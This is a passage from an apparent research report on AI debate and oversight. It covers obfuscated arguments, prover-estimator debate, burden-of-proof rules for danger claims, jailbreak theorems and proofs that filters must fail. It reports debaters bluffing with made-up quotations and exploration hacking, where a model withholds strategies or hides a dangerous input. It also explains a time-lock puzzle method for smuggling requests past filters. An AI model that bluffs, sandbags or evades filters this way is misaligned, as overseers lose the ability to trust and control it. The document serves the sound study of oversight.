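Unlike Bob, an overseer who runs an AI debater on its own computers can save the debater's state just after the envelopes are sealed, open one pair, restore the saved state and open a different pair. The colours stay the same, so enough restarts reveal the colouring of the whole map. Chen and colleagues use this kind of restart in their proofs. In their protocols the prover has to know the full record of questions and judgements behind its claim, and a procedure that restarts the prover can extract that record, although the verifier normally reads only a few entries. This works because they designed the protocols for it, so it isn't guaranteed in an ordinary debate in plain language.

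An instance can also be too long for anyone to write down. This can happen with problems in NEXP, a class like NP except that the proof of a "yes" may be exponentially long. Barnes and Christiano extended debate to NEXP by letting the judge cross-examine separate copies of a debater that cannot communicate. Each copy answers questions about small parts of the instance, and the judge can detect a lie when the answers are inconsistent. The overseer can request any part of the instance but can never see all of it. That is enough for some purposes, such as playing Hex, where a player needs only the next move and not a complete strategy, which on the standard board would have to cover a vast number of positions.

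### Recovering the example with narrower questions

If the winner used a general argument, the overseer can hold further debates about narrower claims. *Fundamentals of Computing* (2020), a set of lecture notes, gives the method for factoring. The overseer asks whether the number has a divisor below some limit, then keeps halving the range. For 221, the remainder test shows that a divisor exists, and the smallest one must be at most 14 because 15 × 15 is more than 221. The overseer can then find it in four debates.

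| Question about 221 | Answer | Possible smallest divisors left |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a divisor above 1 and at most 8? | No | 9 to 14 |
| At most 11? | No | 12 to 14 |
| At most 13? | Yes | 12 or 13 |
| At most 12? | No | 13 |

The overseer can now divide 221 by 13, get 17, and stop relying on the debates.

The same method works for any instance that fits into n bits, and takes about n questions. The overseer asks whether there is a dangerous input whose first bit is 0. If so, the overseer keeps the 0, and if not, the first bit must be 1. The overseer then finds each remaining bit in the same way, keeping the bits already found. *Average-Case Complexity* describes this as a binary search for the solution that comes first in alphabetical order, so it works even if there are many solutions. A prompt of 125 characters, at eight bits each, takes 1,000 questions.

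Small error rates are a serious problem over that many questions. If each debate has an independent 1% chance of error, the chance that all 1,000 answers are right is only about 4 in 100,000. Taking the majority of three debates on each question raises that chance to 74%, and five debates raise it to 99%. For uncertain human judgements, Brown-Cohen and colleagues guarantee only that the honest side wins at least three-fifths of the time. At that rate, the overseer would need roughly 450 debates per question, or 450,000 in all, to have a 99% chance of recovering the prompt.

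Repetition helps only if the judge's errors are independent. Length swayed the judge in the early runs by Kenton and colleagues, and a judge with that weakness will tend to make the same mistake each time. The overseer can at least test the result by running the model on the recovered input. If the model behaves normally, one of the answers was probably wrong. Asking about both halves at every step also helps, because if the judge says neither contains a dangerous input, one of those answers or an earlier "yes" must be false.

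An overseer can look for a better plan in the same way, perhaps by asking whether one exists that keeps the present supplier, and then whether one exists that also keeps the price from rising. But there is no quick test of whether the resulting plan is better, so that claim would need its own debate.

For some problems, an example can be recovered even from very unreliable yes-or-no answers. *Improved Search-to-Decision Reduction for Random Local Functions* (2025) concerns a hidden string of n bits and a long list of outputs, each computed by one fixed rule from a few randomly chosen bits of the string. The yes-or-no question is whether a list came from such a string or is noise. If a program answers this only slightly better than chance, a second program can use it to work out which bits of the hidden string equal each other, and so recover the string with modest probability. The second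 program needs a much longer list of outputs than the first, at least 100 million times longer for a 1,000-bit string and an advantage of 0.1 over chance, ignoring constant factors. The method also relies on the special structure of these functions, and there is no reason to expect dangerous prompts to share it.

### From a proof of failure to a failing input

An overseer may have a general argument that a program must fail on some input. *Constructive Separations and Their Consequences* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2022) studies when such an argument leads to a specific failing input.

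For example, if P and NP are different, any fast program for recognising solvable puzzles must make mistakes, provided the puzzles are of a type general enough to express every question in NP. Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma showed in 2005 how to find a mistake by using the program itself. First, they modify the program so that it answers "solvable" only if it has found a solution, which it searches for by running the original program on narrower versions of the puzzle. Its only possible mistake is then to call a solvable puzzle unsolvable. The statement "this program makes such a mistake on some puzzle of length n" can be written as a puzzle of the same type, which they give to the modified program. Suppose the program does make a mistake at that length. If it answers "solvable", the solution it has found contains a puzzle on which it fails. If it answers "unsolvable", it has made a mistake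 on the puzzle it was just given.

Chen, Jin and colleagues extend this to harder classes. For example, if P and PSPACE are different, a fast procedure can print inputs on which a given fast program fails, though the procedure presumably cannot check that the program fails on them. An overseer could then have a failing input without being able to confirm that the program fails on it.

Other proofs that a program fails don't lead to an example so easily. To tell whether slightly more or slightly less than half the digits in a long binary string are ones, a program has to sample enough digits. It is easy to prove that a program that samples too few must fail on some strings. Yet Chen, Jin and colleagues show that finding a sufficiently simple recipe for writing down such strings would also prove that P and NP are different.

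In one case, no recipe for an example exists. Suppose a program labels every string as one that some much shorter program could print quickly. The label is wrong for almost every string, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. But no fast procedure can print a wrongly labeled string, since that procedure would be a short program that prints the string quickly. Choosing a string by tossing coins would almost certainly produce an example. The proof therefore does not rule out random testing, though no fast program can reliably confirm which strings are examples.

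Ben-David and Ebtehaj (2026), in *The Metacomplexity Structure of Search Problems*, prove a more general result about problems whose solutions are easy to check. A fast program meant to solve such a problem either solves a given input or fails on it, so the combined task, "solve this input or find a failure", is always easy. They deduce that at least one of the two tasks by itself, solving the problem or finding failures in fast programs meant to solve it, has small circuits at infinitely many input sizes. Those sizes may not include the one an overseer cares about, and the proof does not show how to build the circuits. Whether the result also holds for ordinary programs is still open.

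### When narrower questions do not help

Bit-by-bit questioning works only if the debaters can answer the questions. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a follow-up to the work on doubly-efficient debate, describes a case where they can't. Someone multiplies two large secret primes and gives both debaters the product. Either debater can quickly prove that the number is not prime, but neither can tell whether it has a factor in a particular interval, so the judge has no reliable way to decide the first follow-up debate. With a 2,048-bit number, about 1,000 correct answers would reveal the smaller factor, but debaters who could give those answers could have factored the number themselves. Follow-up debates are therefore useful for getting examples that the debaters could already find but had no reason to mention or preferred to hide, though they do not make a hard search easy.

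Even when the debaters are capable, the narrower questions may be unlike any the judge has been tested on. People don't normally ask, "Is there a dangerous input that begins with these 600 bits?" *Average-Case Complexity* notes that the known methods for turning typical-case answers into solutions work only if the answers are right on most of the questions.

In some searches, everyone knows from the start that a solution exists. Complexity theorists call the class of such problems TFNP when every input has a solution and solutions are easy to check. For example, suppose a function gives every computer file a 256-bit fingerprint. There are more possible files than fingerprints, so two files must share one, but if the function is well designed, nobody knows how to find such a pair. An overseer learns nothing from a debate verdict that a matching pair exists, because that was already known.

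One-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse, create a similar gap. *Inaccessible Entropy II* (2021) treats reversing one as the problem of finding an input that produces a given output. Such an input must exist because somebody used one to compute the output. That person knows the input, but others may be unable to find one that works. Someone who plants a backdoor in a model can have the same advantage over its inspectors, as a later section explains.

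In theory, correct yes-or-no answers may also not be enough to find an example. *The Complexity of Decision Versus Search* (Bellare and Goldwasser, 1991) constructs a problem in NP whose solutions no fast program can find, even with a perfect source of answers about whether they exist. The proof assumes that some problems can be solved in doubly exponential time by guessing a proof and checking it, but not in that time without guessing. *On the Computational Power of Extensional ESO* (2025) writes this assumption as EE ≠ NEE, where EE is the class of problems solvable in that time without guessing and NEE is the class solvable with it.

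This limits debate less than it might seem to. In Bellare and Goldwasser's setting, the source answers only questions of the original form, such as "does this puzzle have a solution?" An overseer can also ask "does this puzzle have a solution that begins with 0?" Pitassi and co-authors (1995) note that a search problem can always be reduced to some related yes-or-no problem. For many familiar problems, including map colouring, the narrower question can be rewritten in the original form. So the result matters to an overseer mainly if the debaters can settle the original question but not the narrower ones.

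### Making the winner commit

An overseer who receives an existence verdict can find out whether an example can be recovered. The overseer can first read the whole transcript and ask the winner for an example. If that fails, the overseer can ask the winner which half of the possible inputs contains one, hold a debate on the answer, and repeat this within the chosen half. A debater that can keep choosing the right half and defending its choice will eventually find an example, even if it had none at the start.

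If neither debater can defend an answer, the verdict supports only actions that need no instance, such as withholding the model. A stronger model or a better search method may change that. For a few verdicts the limit is more permanent, because nobody will ever write out an instance with more entries than there are atoms in the universe, and no fast deterministic procedure will print the strings that defeat all such procedures. Most of the other barriers rest on unproved assumptions about how hard a search is. Even without those assumptions, trying every input of 1,000 bits would take up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ attempts.

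The overseer could also require whoever claims that something exists to keep choosing a half or lose. Every win would then come with an example. But a debater with a sound general proof and no way to find an example would lose, and the overseer would miss a true warning. The stricter rule suits an overseer who intends to repair a model or carry out a better plan. A general proof can be enough for an overseer who only has to choose between releasing a model and withholding it.

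## False existence claims that nobody can refute, and forced shutdown

An overseer who accepts general arguments for danger, without insisting on an example, will sometimes accept false ones. Suppose that a model is safe and that a debate will settle whether to release it. The debate could go like this:

1. Alice says that a catastrophic input exists. She cannot show it, she says, because finding it would take more computing power than she has.
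2. Bob disagrees. To prove her wrong he must rule out every input, and there are about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ inputs of 125 characters alone.
3. Bob reports that testers tried a million inputs and found nothing. Alice replies that hers was not among them.
4. The judge weighs the two possible mistakes. Halting a safe model wastes a useful product, but releasing a dangerous one could be a catastrophe, so the judge halts it.
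5. The developer retrains the model and tries again. Alice repeats her claim. It never referred to a particular weakness, so nothing the developer has fixed counts against it.

Alice gains by being vague. If she named an input, Bob could run the model on it and settle the matter.

The critic also doesn't have to be hostile to the model, because a critic rewarded for winning will learn whatever objections win. No published debate experiment seems to have tested exactly this case, in which a critic warns of an input that nobody has seen and the judge can halt the system. The nearest evidence comes from the mathematics debates of Kenton and colleagues, where the critic could claim an error in a correct solution. In one version, the critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions and object only to real flaws. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end.

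The researchers also tried a weaker judge, with hidden reasoning switched off and answers limited to fewer than fifty words. The critic began to bluff, making up quotations from the solution and saying that the solver had misread the question, and the judge was easy to sway. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy nearly back to the level reached with the stronger judge. But a solver accused of a mathematical error can point to the line in question, while Bob has nothing to point to when Alice's input does not exist.

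A better judge would help too. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that debate beat one-sided advice only when the judge was above a certain level of ability.

### Obfuscated arguments

A careful judge may dismiss a bare assertion, but a long argument is harder to dismiss, and a dishonest debater can write one whose flaw nobody can find, including the debater. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), describe encountering such obfuscated arguments in physics debates at OpenAI. They had chosen judges who answered all five questions on a reasoning test correctly but got at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the judges would be attentive but still need the debaters' help.

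To build such an argument, the dishonest debater picks a supporting claim that has about a 50% chance of being true if the main answer is wrong. The claim must sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support the answer if the judge accepts it. The debater then argues that the claim is true and that it implies the answer, and defends both statements in the same way.

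For example, suppose Alice wants to argue that a safe model has a catastrophic input. She might make two statements:

- Training left a mechanism in the model that responds to rare phrases.
- If there is such a mechanism, then a catastrophic input exists.

Since the conclusion is false, exactly one of these two statements is false. (In formal logic, an "if" statement counts as true when its first half is false.) Bob knows this, but not which one to attack. Whichever he picks, Alice can split it in two the same way. After ten rounds of splitting, the full argument has 1,024 statements and only one is false, so a judge who checks one at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding the flaw.

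Bob can only say that there is a mistake somewhere, which is also what a dishonest debater would say about a sound argument. The judge can't easily tell the two cases apart by checking steps, because almost every step in an obfuscated argument is correct. Length doesn't distinguish them either, because honest arguments can also be long. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of each of two honest physics arguments and already had around 30 statements in each. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single statement, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

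As far as the researchers could tell, they could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying. But they had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws, so some of the arguments may have been easier to refute than they seemed.

### The RSA-2048 example

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with the question of whether RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number, has any prime factors other than itself. The number is the product of two large secret primes, so, as in the earlier factoring example, debaters can prove that it is not prime but cannot find its factors.

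The honest debater proves that a number has a factor other than 1 and itself, using a quick test and a short proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X such that a factor is about as likely to lie below it as above it, then claims that there is no factor below X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but cannot say which. The dishonest debater replies that the honest debater's proof also contains an error, but cannot locate it either.

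Each debater now says that an error exists in the other's argument, and neither can produce it. Only the honest debater is right.

A rule that anyone who alleges an error must show it or lose does not help here, because both debaters would lose under it. The two cases differ in how hard an error would be to find. The honest proof is short enough to check in full, so if nobody finds an error in it, there probably isn't one. Nobody would expect to find the error in the dishonest argument, because finding it means factoring the number. Barnes and Christiano think an honest debater could explain this difference to a judge, so they doubt that this example would defeat debate. They worry more about cases where the two arguments look alike, and they point out that people have believed some incorrect proofs for years.

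They conclude that a judge can trust an argument if it is small enough for a search to find any flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws together could overturn it. So if Alice claims that a catastrophic input exists, an overseer can ask her to write out her whole argument. A one-page proof that a judge can check line by line deserves attention even without an example, but an argument with a million essential steps deserves little if the judge has checked only twenty of them.

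### Who has to show an instance

An overseer can also set a rule in advance about who has to prove what. We can compare two such rules using the payoffs from the earlier release decision. Releasing a safe model is worth 10, releasing a dangerous one is worth −90, withholding a model is worth 0, and repairing a dangerous one is worth 8. The prior chance of danger is 5%, so releasing without a debate is worth 5 on average. Suppose someone claims that every model is dangerous, whether or not it is.

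Under a strict rule, the overseer halts the model unless somebody refutes the claim. Suppose true claims always survive and false claims survive with probability u. The overseer gains only when the model is safe and Bob refutes Alice, so the rule's expected value is 0.95 × 10 × (1 − u), or 9.5(1 − u). If u is above about 47%, the overseer would do better with no debate.

Alternatively, the overseer can ignore any claim that comes without an example. Let s be the chance that someone can exhibit a real danger. When someone does, the overseer repairs the model instead of releasing it, which gains 98. This gain is available in 5% of cases, so the rule is worth 5 + 4.9s. That is never worse than having no debate, however many false claims people make.

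| Chance that a false claim survives (u) | Value of halting on every unrefuted claim | Ignoring claims without an instance is better if s is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.5 | 92% |
| 10% | 8.55 | 72% |
| 30% | 6.65 | 34% |
| 47% | 5 | 0% |
| 80% | 1.9 | 0% |

The table does not count repairs under the strict rule. If the overseer also repaired the model whenever an instance turned up, that rule would gain up to 0.4.

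The strict rule does worse than no debate only because the overseer has to follow it. When u is 47%, an unrefuted claim raises the chance of danger from 5% to 10%, the point where releasing and withholding are equally good. Above 47%, so many safe models face unrefuted claims that an overseer free to choose would ignore the claims and release the model, for an average of 5.

If the system is already running and people depend on it, halting it is itself harmful. If halting is worth −5 instead of 0, the strict rule becomes worse than no debate when u reaches about 30%.

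The comparison reverses for much larger harms. If releasing a dangerous model is worth −9,990, an overseer with a 5% prior would withhold the model anyway. Halting on every unrefuted claim is then no worse than having no debate, because a false claim only blocks a release that would not have happened. Ignoring claims that come without an instance would be reckless unless s were above about 98%. So forced shutdown is mainly a problem for systems that the overseer would otherwise release or has already released.

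Both u and s change once people know the rule. If unrefuted claims stop releases, anyone who wants to stop a release will choose the claims that are hardest to refute. Software maintainers already receive many false bug reports, as a later section describes. Requiring an instance gives the claimant a reason to look for one, which should raise s.

### What silence shows

The overseer learns something if Alice is asked for an instance and has none to give. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately analysed a similar situation, in which a seller knows the quality of a product and can prove it to buyers at no cost. The seller with the best product will prove its quality. Buyers then know that the remaining sellers have something worse, so the next best seller has a reason to prove its quality too, and the same reasoning applies to each seller after that. Buyers can therefore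 assume that any seller who offers no proof has the worst product.

Like the seller, Alice is trying to persuade, and she would presumably show an instance if she had one, because it would win her the debate. But buyers can draw such a strong conclusion only because they know that the seller has the information. Alice may have good grounds for believing that a dangerous input exists without knowing what it is. Her silence is evidence that she has no instance, but one may still exist.

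The overseer should lower the estimate further if Alice would have been likely to find a dangerous input. Suppose the prior odds are even, and Alice says a dangerous input exists but shows none. If she would have found a real one 90% of the time, the chance of danger falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.5), or about 9%. If she would have found it only 10% of the time, the chance falls to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.5), or about 47%. With a break-even point of 10%, the overseer should release the model in the first case and withhold it in the second.

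The overseer therefore needs to know how good Alice is at searching. One way to measure this is to plant dangerous behaviour in similar models and count how often she finds the input that triggers it. This test may overestimate her ability if real dangers are better hidden than planted ones.

For Alice's silence to be informative, she must also be trying to win. Buhl and colleagues discuss exploration hacking, in which a model avoids certain strategies during training so that training will not reinforce them. One of their examples is a debater that holds back good counterarguments it does not want people to know about. Alice could likewise stay silent about a dangerous input because she wanted to use it later. Her silence would then show very little, however well she had performed in tests where she had nothing to hide.

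### Prover-estimator debate

In the debates described so far, Bob loses to an obfuscated argument because he has to find its flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) moves that burden to Alice. In this protocol, which first appeared in 2025, Alice is the prover, who builds the argument, and Bob is the estimator, who says how likely its parts are to be true.

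1. Alice makes a claim and Bob estimates the probability that it is true.
2. Alice breaks the claim into subclaims, and Bob gives probabilities for those.
3. Alice picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. That subclaim becomes the new claim, and they repeat the process. In each round, Alice earns a reward if Bob's new figures are inconsistent with his previous ones in the direction she named.
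5. When the claims are simple enough, a person judges the last one, and Alice's final reward depends on how far Bob's figure was from that judgement.

Suppose Alice's argument has ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. In the older debates, Bob had to attack one of them, and he would pick a true one nine times out of ten. In the newer ones, he gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice must find a subclaim where he is badly wrong, but she will most likely choose a true one, for which his figure is only ten points too low. If she splits it into ten again, his figures for the new subclaims will be off by about one point. Her reward depends on the size of his error, so it will be very small.

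Bob's probabilities still add up to a denial of Alice's conclusion, because he can say that exactly one of the ten claims is false without knowing which. If neither debater can locate the flaw, Bob wins. To win by claiming that a catastrophic input exists, Alice would have to show the judge that Bob's doubts are clearly unreasonable, which she can't do with an argument whose flaw she can't find either.

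Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can match any dishonest prover on average without much more computing power than she has. The bound on his extra work includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims in each step. This factor is 4,096 for four subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the theorem suits arguments with only a few subclaims per step.

### The stability condition

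But giving Bob so much room for doubt might also let him discredit a true claim. Suppose Alice has a sound argument with 100 essential steps. Bob gives each step a 1% chance of being false and says that exactly one is false. This denies her conclusion, but each of his probabilities is off by only one percentage point, so Alice gains almost nothing by correcting him.

Under the protocol, an honest Alice is therefore guaranteed to win only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, at every step, when each subclaim has at most a probability ε of flipping between true and false, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of flipping. The 100-step argument has a ρ of 100, since a 1% chance of failure in each step can make the conclusion certain to fail. In the earlier example, where 66 of 99 similar models had a dangerous input and a majority was enough, ρ is about 4, so a 1%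 chance of error about each model could change the conclusion at most about 4% of the time.

This is the same quantity as the sensitivity that Li and colleagues measure in their protocol. The first version of the prover-estimator theorem mistakenly defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, and the July 2026 version corrects the definition.

The guarantee against dishonest provers holds only on average over many questions. That may be enough for training, but an overseer deciding on one release needs the right answer to one question. Li and colleagues' protocol, published in October 2026, gives a guarantee for each question, and under it honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

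### When the debate returns no answer

Prover-estimator debate rejects Alice's case for a true claim when she cannot find a stable argument for it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol cannot distinguish true claims from false ones when the arguments are unstable.

In a debate over whether a dangerous input exists, both sides can lack a stable argument. Alice's argument is unstable if she cannot name an input and relies on a long chain of essential steps. The reply that none of a million inputs is dangerous is also unstable, because it has a sensitivity of a million. If neither side has a better argument, the debate provides no reason to change the prior estimate.

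When the overseer receives no answer, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. If the developer has to establish that the model is safe, the model stays out of use, and Alice gets her shutdown without winning the argument because nobody can prove the opposite. If Alice has to establish that the model is dangerous, the overseer releases it and may miss a real danger that she could support only with a fragile argument. With the payoffs above and a 5% prior, an overseer who receives no answer should release the model, but should withhold it if the possible loss is 9,990.

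The safety case of Buhl and colleagues builds on prover-estimator debate, which they describe as safe for all questions but useful only for stable ones. This is a reasonable tradeoff for the research agent in their example. They limit the argument to low-stakes uses, where a few errors cannot cause an unacceptable outcome. Each paper takes the agent perhaps 12 hours, so discarding one wastes half a day of the company's computing, a much smaller loss than shutting down a service that millions of people use.

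False objections could add up even for the research agent, because its paper must pass every debate. If a false objection survives 5% of the time and the debates are independent, a sound paper has a 36% chance of passing twenty debates. Adding debates therefore makes a sound paper more likely to fail, although it also makes a bad paper less likely to pass.

Buhl and colleagues also need most of the relevant questions to be stable, but they leave a blank where the evidence for this should go. They don't know how to rule out exploration hacking either.

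Practical tests have made little progress. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models (1 to 8 billion parameters) to play prover and estimator on questions about long passages of text. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, with no clear improvement. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims drifted away from the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator assigned nearly everything a probability close to 50%. Guan and Hou did not build any arguments with hidden flaws, so their experiment does not show whether the protocol defeats obfuscation. Current models are far more capable and might learn the game, but that would need to be tested.

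### Penalties for false claims

An overseer could try to deter false claims by penalizing them. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, an essay on debate without the usual splitting into subclaims, proposes that a debater gain 1 point for a convincing rebuttal and lose 2 if the opponent convincingly rebuts it. A debater who concedes loses no more points. If p is the chance that Bob convincingly rebuts her, Alice gains an average of 1 − 2p points by objecting to a release, so she should object only if p is below 50%.

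This discourages objections that Bob can answer, but not the claim that some catastrophic input exists, because he has no convincing answer to it. Raising the penalty does not help. With a penalty of 100 points, Alice should still make any claim that has less than a 1% chance of rebuttal, while a debater with a true warning might keep quiet for fear that the judge would believe a bad reply. A commenter on the essay argued that if every argument has a convincing rebuttal, no scoring rule can make honesty the only stable way to play. The essay's author agreed that nothing then distinguishes honest from dishonest play for sufficiently clever debaters, and conceded that the case for the new scoring was weak.

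The overseer could instead penalise Alice if nobody finds an instance by a deadline. Suppose she gains 1 point for halting the model and loses k points if nobody has found a dangerous input after a year. If her claim is false, she always loses the k points, so any k above 1 should deter her. If it is true, and searchers find the input with probability s, she loses them only with probability 1 − s, so she will still make the claim as long as k is below 1 / (1 − s).

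When s is 90%, the overseer can set the fine anywhere between 1 and 10 and be fairly sure of separating true claims from false ones. When s is 10%, the fine has to lie between 1 and 1.11, and a small misjudgement of Alice's motives would either deter true warnings or let false ones through. The fine therefore works well for dangers that searchers can find, but in those cases the overseer could have insisted on an instance instead. It also assumes that Alice cares only about points. A rival developer, or an AI system with its own reasons for wanting the model shut down, might willingly accept the fine.

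### Temporary restrictions

As a compromise between halting the release and ignoring the claim, the overseer can delay the release for a fixed period, or limit it to a few trusted users for that time, while Alice and a team of testers search for the input. If they find it, the developer repairs the model. Otherwise, the release goes ahead.

Suppose the delay counts as a loss of 1. If the search raises the chance of exhibiting a real danger from s to t, the hold gains 4.9(t − s) − 1 compared with ignoring the claim, so it is worthwhile if the search adds more than about 20 percentage points. That is plausible for a danger that testers could find in a few weeks. If the danger depends on a trigger phrase that nobody could guess in a century, the overseers lose the time and then release the model anyway.

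Alice can also make a new claim as soon as the hold ends. Ten delays in a row would use up the whole value of releasing a safe model, with the same effect as a shutdown. The overseer can prevent this by granting another hold only if Alice provides new evidence, such as an instance or a narrower claim about where to look. But this rule could lead the overseer to reject a second warning that is true, since it may be true even if the first was false and neither came with evidence.

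The overseer also has to keep to the end date despite pressure to extend it. A cautious overseer who could not rule out a catastrophe before the search still cannot rule it out afterwards, and may extend the restriction for the same reason. It helps to decide beforehand how thorough the search must be and what estimated chance of danger is low enough for release. A later section discusses a real case, the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

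## Theorems and forecasts that say a harmful input exists

Alice may be able to use an existing argument that a model has a harmful input. Researchers have published proofs that seem to cover nearly every language model, and if such a proof were reason enough to halt a release, she could use it to halt every release. Other researchers use a small test to forecast how badly a model will behave over far more queries than anyone has tried. Such a proof or forecast can be correct even when nobody has a harmful input to show.

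### How a prompt can bring out a rare behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a mixture of two sources of text, one badly behaved and one well behaved:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here P gives the probability of each text, P₋ and P₊ are its badly behaved and well-behaved parts, and α is the weight of the bad part before any prompt. Safety training can make α tiny, but a prompt shifts the weights because it is evidence about which part is producing the text.

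A second number, β, measures how different the two parts are and determines how fast the weights shift. On average, each sentence typical of the bad part multiplies the odds in that part's favour by roughly e^β or more. If α is 2 in a billion and β is 5, each such sentence multiplies the odds by about 148, and four sentences make the two parts about equally likely.

The theorem guarantees that some prompt of (1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) sentences will make the model behave almost as badly as its bad part. Wolf and colleagues score behaviour from −1 to +1, and ε is the largest allowed gap between the model's average score and the bad part's. With an ε of 0.01, six sentences are enough in the example. If safety training made α a million times smaller, eight would be enough, because the length grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. Picking the best-behaved of 1,000 answers to each prompt,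 with α unchanged, would raise the number needed from six to seven.

To test the theory, the researchers trained a copy of Llama 2 13B chat, an open model from Meta, to be disagreeable. They then fed the copy's sentences to the original model, which began to behave the same way after about three sentences, roughly as the theory predicted. A standard instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence.

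Wolf and colleagues summarise their result as covering any behaviour with a non-zero probability, but the theorem also requires the bad part of the model to stay distinguishable from the good part however long the text gets, and to behave badly after every possible prompt. If a model produced working attack code once in a billion tries through a fluke of word choice, and no distinct part of it did so persistently, the theorem would not guarantee a prompt that brings this out. The theorem also scores behaviour one sentence at a time, so it does not guarantee that any prompt will produce a long and accurate set of instructions.

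### Why a theorem about nearly every model cannot rank them

If the theorem applies to two models, each has a prompt that makes it misbehave, so the theorem gives an overseer no reason to choose one over the other. Like a debate verdict, it also adds little to a decision about releasing a single model if the overseer already assumed that the model had a jailbreak. But it could change the plans of a developer who saw no need for monitoring because they believed their training had removed every jailbreak.

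The formula gives different results for different models. Wolf and colleagues estimate that log 1/α lies between 18 and 30 for the Llama models they studied, which puts α between about 1 in 66 million and 1 in 10 trillion. They estimate β at 5 to 20. The formula guarantees a harmful prompt of two sentences for a model with the rarest bad part and a β of 20, and one of five sentences for a model with the most common bad part and a β of 5. So a model that misbehaves less often without prompting may need less prompting to misbehave. The researchers found some sign that safety training has this effect, since β was about five times higher in a model after safety training than before it, but they leave this as a conjecture.

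The formula gives only a sufficient length, so a shorter harmful prompt may exist. Even if the formula guarantees a harmful prompt of 50 sentences, a one-sentence prompt could also cause harm, so limiting prompts to 40 sentences would not make the model safe. The estimates of α and β are also rough. Nobody can separate a real model into its two parts, so the researchers had to use specially trained copies.

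A short prompt can still be hard to find. Someone typing sentences at random would almost never type the right three. Wolf and colleagues had a quick method because they could train a badly behaved copy of the model. An outsider cannot do that when the developer keeps the model's weights private, and would have to hope that sentences from another badly behaved model worked. The overseer can therefore learn something from the theorem about how easy such a prompt is to find, but not how much time or money an attacker would need.

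### Proofs that filters must fail

Developers often add filters that check prompts before the model sees them, or check answers before the user does. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that no fast prompt filter can protect every model. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a set amount of computation to solve. An attack could work like this:

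1. The attacker locks a harmful request inside a puzzle.
2. The attacker writes an innocent-looking message, using the puzzle to make the word choices that would otherwise be random.
3. The model recovers the puzzle from the wording, solves it and carries out the request.
4. The filter has too little time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution the message is indistinguishable from ordinary text.

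This works only if the filter is much faster than the model. Ball and colleagues consider that realistic, because a developer with a trustworthy filter as powerful as the model could use the filter instead of the model.

But the theorem shows only that some model defeats such filters. An ordinary chatbot does not look for puzzles in people's word choices, and Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct may be contrived. They reply that contrived weaknesses have caused real losses, as in 2016, when attackers used one to steal over $60 million from a contract on the Ethereum blockchain. That is a good reason not to promise that a filter will protect every model, but it does not show that the filter on a particular model will fail.

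Their result for output filters is similar. For any model, they construct a second model that gives harmful answers, and no efficient filter can tell these answers apart from the first model's, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The result requires a kind of harm that is hard to recognise because, as they point out, an output filter is easy to build if harm is easy to spot in an answer.

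Some systems rewrite suspicious prompts instead of blocking them. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no such rewriter can simultaneously leave safe prompts unchanged, give similar prompts similar rewrites, and make every result strictly safe. To see why, suppose prompts lie on a line from 0 to 1, where the position is the level of danger and anything below 0.5 is safe. The rewriter leaves 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged. Since it treats similar prompts similarly, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged, and 0.5 is not strictly safe.

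This failure may be very small. A rewriter could turn every prompt x above 0.5 into 1 − x, leaving only 0.5 itself as a failure. To prove that a whole region of prompts stays dangerous, Bhatt and colleagues must also assume that danger rises faster near the boundary than the rewriter can reduce it. The theorem doesn't cover a system that refuses prompts above a cutoff, because such a system can treat two nearly identical prompts very differently. It also doesn't cover safety training, output filters or human review.

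In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) study filters that must block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one. They prove that if a model can produce any finite text, a perfect filter exists exactly when some algorithm can decide whether a text breaks the rule. Such an algorithm exists for a list of banned phrases, but not for the rule "never write a program that would delete the user's files", because no algorithm can predict what every program will do. Any filter for that rule makes infinitely many mistakes.

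A filter can make infinitely many mistakes and still make them very rarely in use. Amer and colleagues show that, for any fixed pattern of use, some filter blocks everything forbidden and wrongly blocks permitted outputs as rarely as one likes, say less than once in a million times, although there is no general method for building it. A perfect filter also exists in principle if outputs have a maximum length. A monitor that sees every action of a running program can stop each deletion just before it happens, without predicting anything. Amer and colleagues advise rule-makers to state a tolerated error rate for a particular use and adversary, and someone then has to measure the actual rate.

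### Forecasting the worst of many queries

Low-probability behaviour turns up in ordinary models if testers ask often enough. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open models, without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer, but complied at least once with 74.0% when they sampled 10,000 answers to each request. It looked slightly safer than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but less safe after about 1,000 samples per request.

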